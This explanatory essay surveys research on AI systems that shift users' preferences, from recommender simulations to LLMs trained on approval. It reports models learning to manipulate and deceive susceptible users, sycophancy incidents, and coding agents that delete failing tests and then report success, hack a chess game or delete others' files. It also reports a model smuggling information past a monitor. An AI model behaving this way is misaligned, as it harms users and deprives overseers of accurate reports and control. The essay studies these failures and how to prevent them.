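Suppose that varied content earns a recommender 0.5 clicks a step on average and leaves the person's tastes alone. Pushing a single topic earns only 0.3 clicks a step for five steps, while the person is still lukewarm about it, and 0.8 a step afterwards. Over $H$ steps, with $H$ at least 5, varied content earns $0.5H$ and pushing earns

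$$0.3\times 5+0.8\,(H-5)=0.8H-2.5.$$

| Steps counted | Varied content | Pushing one topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 21.5 |

A myopic learner compares 0.5 with 0.3 and never pushes, while a learner that counts nine or more steps does better by pushing. Many learners multiply the reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay instead of using a cut-off. Pushing gives them more reward if $0.3+0.5\gamma^5 > 0.5$, which requires a $\gamma$ above about 0.83.

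Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, proved a general version of this for a person who has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the original set. When the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy changes the person if the horizon is long enough, because the gain at each step eventually outweighs the one-time loss.

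The theorem describes the best strategy, but trial and error may not find it. If the five pushes have to come in a row, a learner that pushes at random on one step in 20 will make all five from a given starting point about three times in ten million. From shorter runs, it learns only that pushing loses clicks. But on a platform with 400 million users, about 125 would get all five pushes by chance.

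A longer horizon can also remove a reason to influence people. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, clickbait brings more reward at first but leaves the reader disillusioned, which lowers later rewards. A myopic learner shows it anyway, while one with a longer horizon shows it only at the final step, when there are no later rewards to lower. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

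### Finding a control incentive in a diagram

The horizon example requires numbers that designers rarely have. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to look for control incentives that requires knowing only what affects what. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, in which squares stand for decisions, diamonds for the score and circles for everything else, and arrows run from causes to effects. In a recommender's diagram, arrows run from the choice of posts to the reader's opinions, from those opinions to clicks, and directly from the choice of posts to clicks.

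Their definition asks whether the system's decision $D$ can affect the score $U$ by way of some variable $X$. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, under every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and given what the system observes, some decision $d$ makes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U_{X_d}\big]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[U\big],$$

where $U_{X_d}$ is the score if $X$ took the value that $d$ would have given it and the system's actual decision stayed the same. Suppose the best choice for a reader is a football article, which they click on half the time. An angry political post would have put them in a mood in which they click on that same article only 30% of the time. The difference comes entirely through their mood, so there is a control incentive on mood. In this case it is a reason to keep the reader calm.

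Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision allows a control incentive on $X$ exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the score. The reader's opinions before the system arrives don't meet this condition because no arrow reaches them from the system's decision, even though they affect clicks and the system would gain if it could choose them. An earlier definition counted such variables, but *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) rejects it for overstating incentives by including events the agent cannot bring about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) finds that the same kind of path is necessary for an agent to cause an outcome intentionally.

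Whether a learner gains from changing people's preferences depends on how far ahead it looks. If today's recommendation changes only tomorrow's preferences, and the learner ignores tomorrow's clicks, changing preferences can't raise its score. *Path-specific objectives* are meant to achieve a similar result in learners that do look ahead.

Finding a path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of incentives. The horizon example would have the same diagram if pushing led to 0.4 clicks per step instead of 0.8, but then no learner would gain by pushing.

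A system can change people's preferences even when there is no such path. Suppose a video service rewards its recommender purely for choosing short clips. Viewers might lose their taste for long films, even though that taste has no effect on the reward. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition that covers such side effects. Under it, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes people's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing.

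### Russell's claim about predictable users

The best-known claim that this is already happening comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks does best by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable", and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He repeated the argument to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023). His evidence was theoretical analysis and simulations, including some he had published with Micah Carroll and two others in 2022. For the link between extreme views and predictability, he appealed to common sense. He said outside researchers couldn't run large-scale tests because social media companies were secretive and uncooperative.

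Reinforcement learning rewards a recommender system for changing people's preferences only if different preferences would earn it more reward than the current ones, its recommendations can produce those preferences, and the extra reward is large enough to make up for the delay.

A recommender that maximises clicks is rewarded for making people reliably enthusiastic, not merely predictable. Imagine a reader who wants either politics or sport each morning, with equal probability, and clicks only on the one they want. A recommender that can't tell which it is averages 0.5 clicks a day. If the reader loses interest in politics and wants sport every day, it gets 1. A reader who never clicks is just as predictable but gives it none. A system scored on how well it *predicts* clicks would do equally well with the sport reader and the one who never clicks. Extreme views help a click-maximiser only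 if people who hold them click more reliably on something it can show them, and a devotion to gardening might help just as much.

Whether recommendations can move people far enough is also uncertain, since field experiments have found effects on opinion ranging from undetectable to modest.

The delay raises another doubt. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, the poster accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change people but doubts that current ones do. The poster suspects that any gain from making people more predictable would be lost in the noise and small next to the gain from showing people what they already like. The poster also separates changing what people want from telling them about something new. Introducing someone to a YouTube channel may lead to many later clicks without changing their tastes.

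The point about noise is weaker for a large platform. If a strategy raised the chance of a later click from 50% to 50.5%, the difference would be four times its standard error with 320,000 people in each of two groups. The point about easier gains is stronger, but it weakens as recommenders improve. Once a system matches people's current tastes nearly as well as it can, changing those tastes may be one of the few ways left to raise its score.

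### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, applied the diagrams to recommenders that learn by reinforcement. They point out that these systems typically record what people click on but not why. Suppose Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends were in the photos. The recommender's records of them are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for a person's real interests. Reading can change those interests, so the diagram has a path from each recommendation, through the person's interests, to later clicks.

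In their terms, user tampering is *learnable* if the recommender could raise its expected reward by influencing this hidden variable. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect interests.

#### The design

Their simulated recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing every time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earned 1 for each click. It trained on five users with these starting chances of clicking:

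| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong left** | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Moderate left** | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| **Centrist** | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| **Moderate right** | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| **Strong right** | 10% | 10% | 40% |

In the simulation, showing a left-wing user a right-wing article made them more likely to click on left-wing articles afterwards. Their chance of clicking was multiplied by a random factor that averaged more than 1, and was capped at 75%. Right-wing users reacted to left-wing articles in the corresponding way, while the centrist user's preferences stayed the same whatever they were shown. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

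Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender using Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999, far above the 0.83 needed in the horizon example. They then ran the trained policy 10,000 times on each user.

#### The results

With left-wing users, the recommender spent most of the first quarter of each run on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the users' leanings. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, even though these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave the centrist user centrist articles. The same three phases appeared with four users who were not part of the training.

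This recommender both revised its estimate of a user's preferences and changed those preferences. It had to infer which side the user was on before it could push them further that way. It could then have just provided what the user already liked, but it strengthened the preference first.

How many clicks the system gains by polarising a user depends on the polarisation factor, which the researchers built into the simulation. For the strong-left user, showing only left-wing articles gets about 12 clicks if their tastes don't change. If the factor were always 1.1, seven right-wing articles would bring the user to the ceiling, and the total would be about 18 clicks. With a factor of 1.02, polarising the user would never increase the total. The simulation therefore shows that Q-learning can find the strategy when it increases clicks, but not that the strategy would increase clicks with real people.

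Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of each run and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned similar rewards. They see this as an added reason for concern, because repeated training kept leading to polarisation even though a safer policy could earn nearly as much. But the alternative also caused some polarisation. About three of its ten random recommendations would have come from the opposing side, and each would have raised later clicks. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the reward came from polarising people.

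Their definition of exploitation requires a different comparison, with a recommender trained in a setting where recommendations don't change people's preferences. They instead inferred exploitation from the pattern of recommendations, using the centrist as a partial control. The inference is reasonable, because a recommender would otherwise be unlikely to keep showing people articles they rarely click on.

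The paper uses a simple form of Q-learning because it is guaranteed to approach the best policy. The neural-network versions used on large platforms have no such guarantee and might settle on a harmless policy instead.

Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, extended the idea to deliberate manipulation by simulating recommenders that were rewarded for polarising or depolarising users. The change in opinion was the goal, not a means of getting clicks. Sparr did not set out to prove that anyone is doing this now.

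### Recommenders trained for later engagement

Some companies train recommenders on delayed rewards. Someone replying to the forum question pointed out that Facebook has experimented with a deep Q-network, a neural-network form of Q-learning, to adjust its notifications. That method takes later rewards into account, though the person replying couldn't tell whether a myopic method would have worked as well. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on using reinforcement learning to keep people coming back to a very large short-video service. Such objectives can make people's preferences affect the reward, but training a system this way doesn't show that it has learned to change those preferences.

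Two field studies published in 2026 bear on whether user tampering would increase reward, although neither was designed to test it. Netflix's improved recommender increased viewing without narrowing people's choices. The bedtime reminders on the Chinese short-video platform come closer to the horizon example, because a one-week push led to weeks of heavier use. But use rose immediately, and Luo and colleagues think the push revealed tastes that people already had.

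User tampering is hard to detect. Engagement can rise after a push either because the person changed or because the system corrected its model of them, and a company that tracks only engagement cannot tell which.

### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues argue that rewarding a system for giving people what they really want, instead of for clicks, leaves open a harder question about which preferences should count when they change. In one of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that and order fast food. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then be truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

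They formalise such cases as *dynamic reward Markov decision processes*. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has states $s$, actions $a$ and one fixed reward function. Their version adds the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, including beliefs and moods. Actions can change $\theta$, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The total over $H$ steps is

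$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

and someone has to decide which $\theta$ to use. Including preferences in the state, as in the horizon example, lets a computer solve the problem but doesn't make that decision.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob as he is now rates being shown them at −100 a step and being left alone at 10. As a believer, he would rate being shown them at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, the totals are:

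| Whose preferences count | Always show conspiracies | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob's at the start** | −300 | 30 |
| **Bob's at each moment** | 100 | 30 |
| **Bob's at the end** | 300 | 30 |

Scoring each step by the preferences Bob has at that moment favours changing them, since one step at −100 is followed by 100 at every later step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement on engagement implicitly score this way, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Scoring every step by Bob's final preferences favours changing them even if only one step counts, because the changed preferences are then the only ones used.

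A defender of the moment-by-moment standard could say that if the numbers are right, Bob really is better off as a believer. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes ratings given by different versions of the same person can be compared. Letting the present Bob object more strongly doesn't help either. If he rated the first step at −1,000, converting him would still produce a higher total reward, but from the thirteenth step instead of the third. If he could keep raising his objection to match the horizon, the believer could raise his own ratings in response, and the two could go on doing this forever.

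#### Judging by the original preferences

Using Bob's initial preferences gives the right answer here only because he starts out sceptical. If he already believed in conspiracy theories when the designers recorded his preferences, the system would keep showing them to him. If he later came to doubt them, it would push him back towards believing. Recording his preferences again from time to time might not help, because if the system had kept him believing, he would still ask for conspiracy theories.

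Judging an assistant by a person's original preferences can even lead it to push the person away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it would make him unhappy. An assistant judged by that ambition should get him to become one. Derek then comes to hate the life and rates every further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because only his old preferences count.

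#### Five other standards

Carroll and colleagues examine five more standards, each of which goes wrong in at least one of their examples:

- Using the preferences a person would have developed without the system avoids freezing them at their starting point. But Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the assistant still makes him a poet.
- Forbidding the system to alter how preferences would naturally develop rules out influence altogether. In most of their examples, it also rules out doing anything.
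- Counting only the immediate reward leads to clickbait.
- Picking out one version of the person as authoritative, such as a better-informed self, works if the choice is right. But somebody has to make that choice, and choosing the ambitious Derek leads to the same misery.
- Requiring every version of the person to rate the system's behaviour at least as highly as inaction protects them all. If any version objects, as the sceptical Bob does, the system may be able to do nothing.

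The examples are tiny and use numbers the researchers chose. They show that each standard can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without having settled whose preferences count.

### Influence that people welcome

A good teacher changes what pupils enjoy, and people use therapy and fitness apps because they want to change. A rule against influencing preferences would make such tools useless.

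Carroll and colleagues strengthen this objection with the case of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. These are the same numbers as in Bob's case, so a rule based only on them must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracies would want the trainer to nudge Diana.

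One reply is that the numbers omit something important, and that a fuller description would distinguish the cases. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that designers could collect all the relevant information for a system that deals with so many kinds of influence. The unanimity standard allows some teaching without that information. For example, it permits French lessons for a student who wants to learn and is glad afterwards, because the student approves both before and after. But it would stop a teacher from pressing a bored pupil who would later be grateful, and the trainer from nudging Diana.

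Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes in people's preferences from unwelcome ones. They argue that a recommender should also learn users' *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. Someone with a guilty pleasure enjoys a film and wishes they didn't. Ashton and Franklin also want the recommender to ask permission before showing users something likely to change their preferences. They compare this with film ratings, which warn people about a film's content before they watch it.

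This could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Even on the couch, Diana may wish she enjoyed exercise, while Bob does not want to become a conspiracy theorist. The system would have to ask them before influencing them, because Bob might well be pleased with the change once he had been converted.

Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they concede that a recommender might try to change those too, so that users approve of changes to their other preferences. A system that earns clicks only from changes its users have approved would have a control incentive on their approval, because its recommendations could affect its score by changing their meta-preferences.

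## Language-model assistants trained on their users' approval

Chatbot developers already collect a simple form of approval through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. If they train the next version on those ratings, they are using the judgments of people whom the assistant's answers have influenced. The answers also influence later training data, because people paste them into web pages, reports and code.

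### Whether predicting text can become acting

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) describes a language model as an unusual active inference agent, for which training is a kind of perception and answers are actions. Many researchers instead see it as a passive predictor, because it starts by learning to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of existing text. But someone may carry out a plan that an assistant suggested, or write about a new idea they got from it, and some of the results become text on the internet. The models of 2023 had no quick way to observe those results, because a company trained a new model about once a year and most of the old model's effects never reached the new one's training data.

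Kulveit and colleagues expected companies to close this loop for commercial reasons. A model's published text could end up in its successor's training data, or a company could fine-tune new versions on conversations with users. The tightest loop would update the model continuously from users' responses, and Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer comes close. They predicted that models in such a loop would learn to change the world to match their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents. They based this on the theory and did not test it.

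Next-token training does not reward a model for changing the world, because the text it has to predict already exists. If this year's model makes writing on the web more uniform, next year's model will predict that writing more accurately, but its training will not strengthen whatever in the old model caused the change. That would take some form of selection, such as a company keeping whichever line of models had the lowest error on new web text. Without selection, writing may still drift towards what models predict, but training does not favour models for causing the drift.

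A more recent essay, *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, argues that prediction can turn into action without any reward. After an agent writes "I will now run the tests", the most probable continuation is the command that runs them, and the software around the model executes it. The essay defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely because the predictor holds it. A goal is a belief that the predictor considers probable and expects to depend on its own actions. For someone about to pick up a glass of water, "I will be hydrated" is a goal, but "the sun will rise" isn't.

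By this definition, the man who expects to drink too much at a party has the goal of getting drunk, even while he asks his friends to stop him. The definition also leaves out goals that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal. The essay suggests that these goals come from a bias so strong that other beliefs adapt to it, much like the feverish agent's fixed prior of 37 °C.

The essay's main example is a set of safety tests that Google DeepMind ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini often recognised that a scenario was artificial, and in about a quarter of those cases it still behaved unethically. Its behaviour depended on whether it took the scenario for a puzzle or a trap. In one case its reasoning included the sentence "This perfectly fits the scenario." The essay interprets this behaviour as a predictor completing the most coherent story. But a system with stable preferences might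 also act differently once it concludes nothing real is at stake, so the tests don't favour either explanation.

Training on users' ratings is different from next-token training because it does reward a model for its effects on people.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training can produce. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. After each batch of conversations, they trained the model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then repeated the process with the new version. They used four kinds of conversation:

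| Conversation | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Therapy-style talk** | Encouraging a user's harmful urge | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| **Booking a trip** | Not mentioning an error that the user couldn't see | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| **Advice about a risky activity** | Getting the user to try it, since they would enjoy it and rate later answers higher | Leave out the risks |
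| **Political questions** | Agreeing with the user | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy conversations, users rated a single answer, so even a myopic learner could pick up the behaviour. The booking and advice conversations had two turns, and there the model also gained by changing what the user did or wanted. For example, if it couldn't book a flight to New York, it might ask whether the user really wanted to go in such weather. A user who gave up the trip would no longer need the booking.

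#### Singling out susceptible users

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible, using background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent and preferred responsible advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the rest appropriate answers. It could also learn whom to target from other cues, without descriptions that called users gullible.

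An example with invented numbers shows why training favours this strategy. Suppose harmful encouragement raises approval from 20% to 90% among susceptible users and lowers it from 80% to 10% among everyone else. If 2% of users are susceptible, encouraging everyone gets 11.6% approval, encouraging nobody gets 78.8%, and encouraging only the susceptible users gets 80.2%. Targeting gets the most approval, but a company watching its average rating would see an improvement of only 1.4 percentage points over encouraging nobody.

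#### Failed fixes

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data. The harmful behaviour in therapy conversations remained even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The model scored better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had barely detected the problem to begin with, and they showed no change in the model that targeted 2% of users.

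The researchers also had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, discard conversations it judged harmful before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. In the therapy conversations, the filter caught most of the openly harmful answers, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

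When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

This is an early result from small models and simulated users. The researchers repeated the training with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters and found the same pattern. They also tried optimising over longer conversations, of up to ten turns, but the training was too unstable to show whether this makes manipulation worse. Later work has studied separate parts of the loop with real people.

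### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this change, combined with others, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

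Users' approval also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI had given the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' positive response. Approval therefore served both as a reward during training and as a way of choosing between versions. Removing thumbs-up data from training would have left approval's role in that choice unchanged, and choosing between versions by their results can favour influence on users, just as population-based training did.

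Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI now treats behaviour problems in a model as a reason to block its release, even when user tests look good.

The incident shows that the pressure towards agreement exists outside simulations. It's unclear how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. There is also no evidence that GPT-4o had learned to make its users easier to please, since it could have won their approval just by agreeing with the opinions they already had.

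Sycophancy has persisted since then. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists a sycophancy score of 17.0% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released in November 2026.

### What agreement does to users

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 language models with human judges on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

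The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. They had made the assistant sycophantic for half of the participants. On a seven-point scale, this half rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Another 804 people read an answer to an imagined dispute, and the differences were larger, at 2.0 and 1.5 points.

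In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. An answer that worsened people's judgement would therefore have earned a higher reward in training.

Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do right after the conversations, so the experiments don't show whether anyone failed to apologise or whether the effect lasted. They also didn't include a group that had no conversation, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference came from the flattery and how much from the other assistant's pushback.

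### Real conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used Claude models to classify conversations by whether they could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values. The team calls this *disempowerment potential*, rather than disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did afterwards.

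Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development. In 0.048% of all conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed.

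Most of the distortion came from assistants agreeing with users, and invented facts were much less common. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built further claims on it. They rarely tested these beliefs.

The researchers also examined ratings from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations. Those with at least a moderate risk got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when a user had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, for instance after sending a message it had drafted. Users can thus rate a harmful conversation highly if they don't notice the harm.

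It doesn't follow that Anthropic's training rewards such answers. Companies often train a *preference model* to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Sharma and colleagues took one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers and tested it on 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. Picking the answer it scored highest from up to 32 candidates barely changed the rate of such replies. This is better than the result in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, but the preference model did little to correct the problem.

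In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The assistant may have gradually changed its users, people may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a different group may have started leaving ratings. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations, and they did not follow individual users across conversations.

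### Whether people's beliefs and writing become more alike

Language models learn what people believe, repeat it to them, and then learn from what people write next. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that this loop could reduce the variety of human beliefs and eventually lead a population to settle on false ones. It supports the hypothesis with a Bayesian model and with simulations in which language models stand in for people.

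A similar loop could make writing more uniform. Suppose people end 60% of their letters with "Best wishes", and an assistant that always suggests the most common ending writes a quarter of all letters. The share rises to 70%. If people's own habits stay the same, it stays there no matter how often the company retrains the assistant. If people copy the endings they see, it climbs to 78%, 83% and then 87% over the next three rounds of retraining. An assistant that chose endings in proportion to their use would leave the share at 60%. In this example, variety falls because the assistant overuses the most common ending and people copy it, even though the assistant isn't rewarded for making anyone predictable.

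An assistant that gives everyone the same answer makes people more alike, while a sycophantic one that agrees with each user's politics may leave them as far apart as before, or further. People may also come to agree because they have learned something true, so a loss of diversity doesn't prove that they are wrong. Researchers would need to check whether the shared beliefs are accurate as well as count how many different beliefs remain.

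### Agents that change the test

AI agents that write software can change the conditions of a task as well as the opinions of the person who set it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a set of tests. It deleted a failing test, then reported that it had converted the tests successfully. Zhang's team at the research organisation Transluce used a language model to look for such behaviour in 8,600 real sessions. In sessions from a public collection, the team found severe cases of agents overstating their success in 1.8% and severe cases of agents weakening the review of their work without permission in 1.9%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%.

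Agents have also altered games they were told to win. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research told models to beat a much stronger chess program. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board.

Researchers call this *reward hacking*. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In Gray Swan's tests of 20 models, agents cheated in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

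According to Faisal, Gray Swan's figures include altered tests, but also agents that reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or that act without permission. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The overall rate therefore doesn't measure how often agents tamper with the scoring.

Some apparent cheating may come from unclear instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess as a test of "your ability", and Astra secretly used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When the instructions defined ability as relying on its own thinking, Astra did not use the program in any of five attempts.

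An agent that deletes a failing test changes the world, but not to protect a mistaken model of it. In Zhang's example, the agent's reasoning recorded that the test was failing, so its model of the code was right on that point. Leaving the test alone would have kept its prediction true. The chess case is similar, because an agent with evidence that its opponent is much stronger should predict a loss, and o3 edited the board to avoid one. In both cases, the agent acted to get a passing result or a win, regardless of what it had predicted.

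Like Wentworth's conversion, calling "all tests pass" a prior preference only rewrites the score as a probability distribution. A defender of active inference could use this description to say that the agent acted to fulfil that preference.

However, pursuit of a score doesn't explain every case. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated without having seen anyone else do so. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, even though the label gave them little reason to expect a better score. This seems to fit the self-prediction argument better, in which a cheat in the shared record makes another cheat the most likely continuation.

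## Safeguards that remove the incentive to change people

When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of their training data, the assistant sometimes learned to steer users in ways the filter missed. Developers can instead change the objective so that influencing people earns no reward, which avoids the need to recognise every form of manipulation. Joint scoring rules do this for forecasts that influence decisions. For systems that could change what people want, researchers have proposed short horizons, path-specific objectives and reward learning that the system cannot influence.

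We can test all of these safeguards on the horizon example. The recommender in that example got 0.5 clicks a step by showing varied content. Pushing one topic got it 0.3 clicks a step for five steps, then 0.8 a step once the reader had come to like the topic.

### Short horizons

A developer can train the recommender to maximise only the clicks on its next recommendation. The later clicks that pushing the reader would bring then earn no credit, so varied content scores higher. For this reader, any horizon of up to eight steps gives the same result.

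How short the horizon must be depends on how quickly people change. If two pushes were enough to win the reader over, pushing would be worthwhile at a horizon of four steps, so a horizon of eight would be too long to remove the incentive. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) calculates the limit for an assistant that can make its users more reliant on it. In his example, an answer that builds dependence, perhaps by flattering the user, loses the assistant 0.1 in approval now. It then adds up to 0.01 in every later round, because people who rely on an assistant question it less. Each round counts 5% less than the one before. In a 15-round session, one such answer at the start regains 0.097, less than it lost. In a 16-round session it regains 0.102, so the best strategy changes.

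Ending the relationship every 15 rounds would therefore remove the incentive. But the proof assumes that each reset returns the user's reliance to zero, and wiping an assistant's memory doesn't make its user forget how helpful it was. Oberman adds that a reset doesn't undo earlier steering, and that users lose the benefits of memory and continuity.

#### Getting some foresight back

A one-step learner also misses things that people would welcome. Given the same numbers, it would never recommend a cookery course that bores a beginner for five lessons and delights them afterwards.

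Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to recover some of this usefulness with MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). Training still optimizes only one step ahead, but an overseer adds a reward for actions they expect to be useful later. If the overseer adds 0.4 for the cookery course and nothing for pushing, the course scores 0.7 and beats varied content, while pushing stays at 0.3. Training rewards a long-term plan only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

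Using the same test for control incentives, the researchers proved that such an agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards. It still has a control incentive on the approval, so it can gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is.

Researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for correct tests and for passing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. With MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on separate, more thorough tests. In another task, about loan applications, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to smuggle forbidden information past a monitor for use in its own later decision, while training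 with MONA did not. Both tasks had only two steps, and neither involved a user whose preferences could change.

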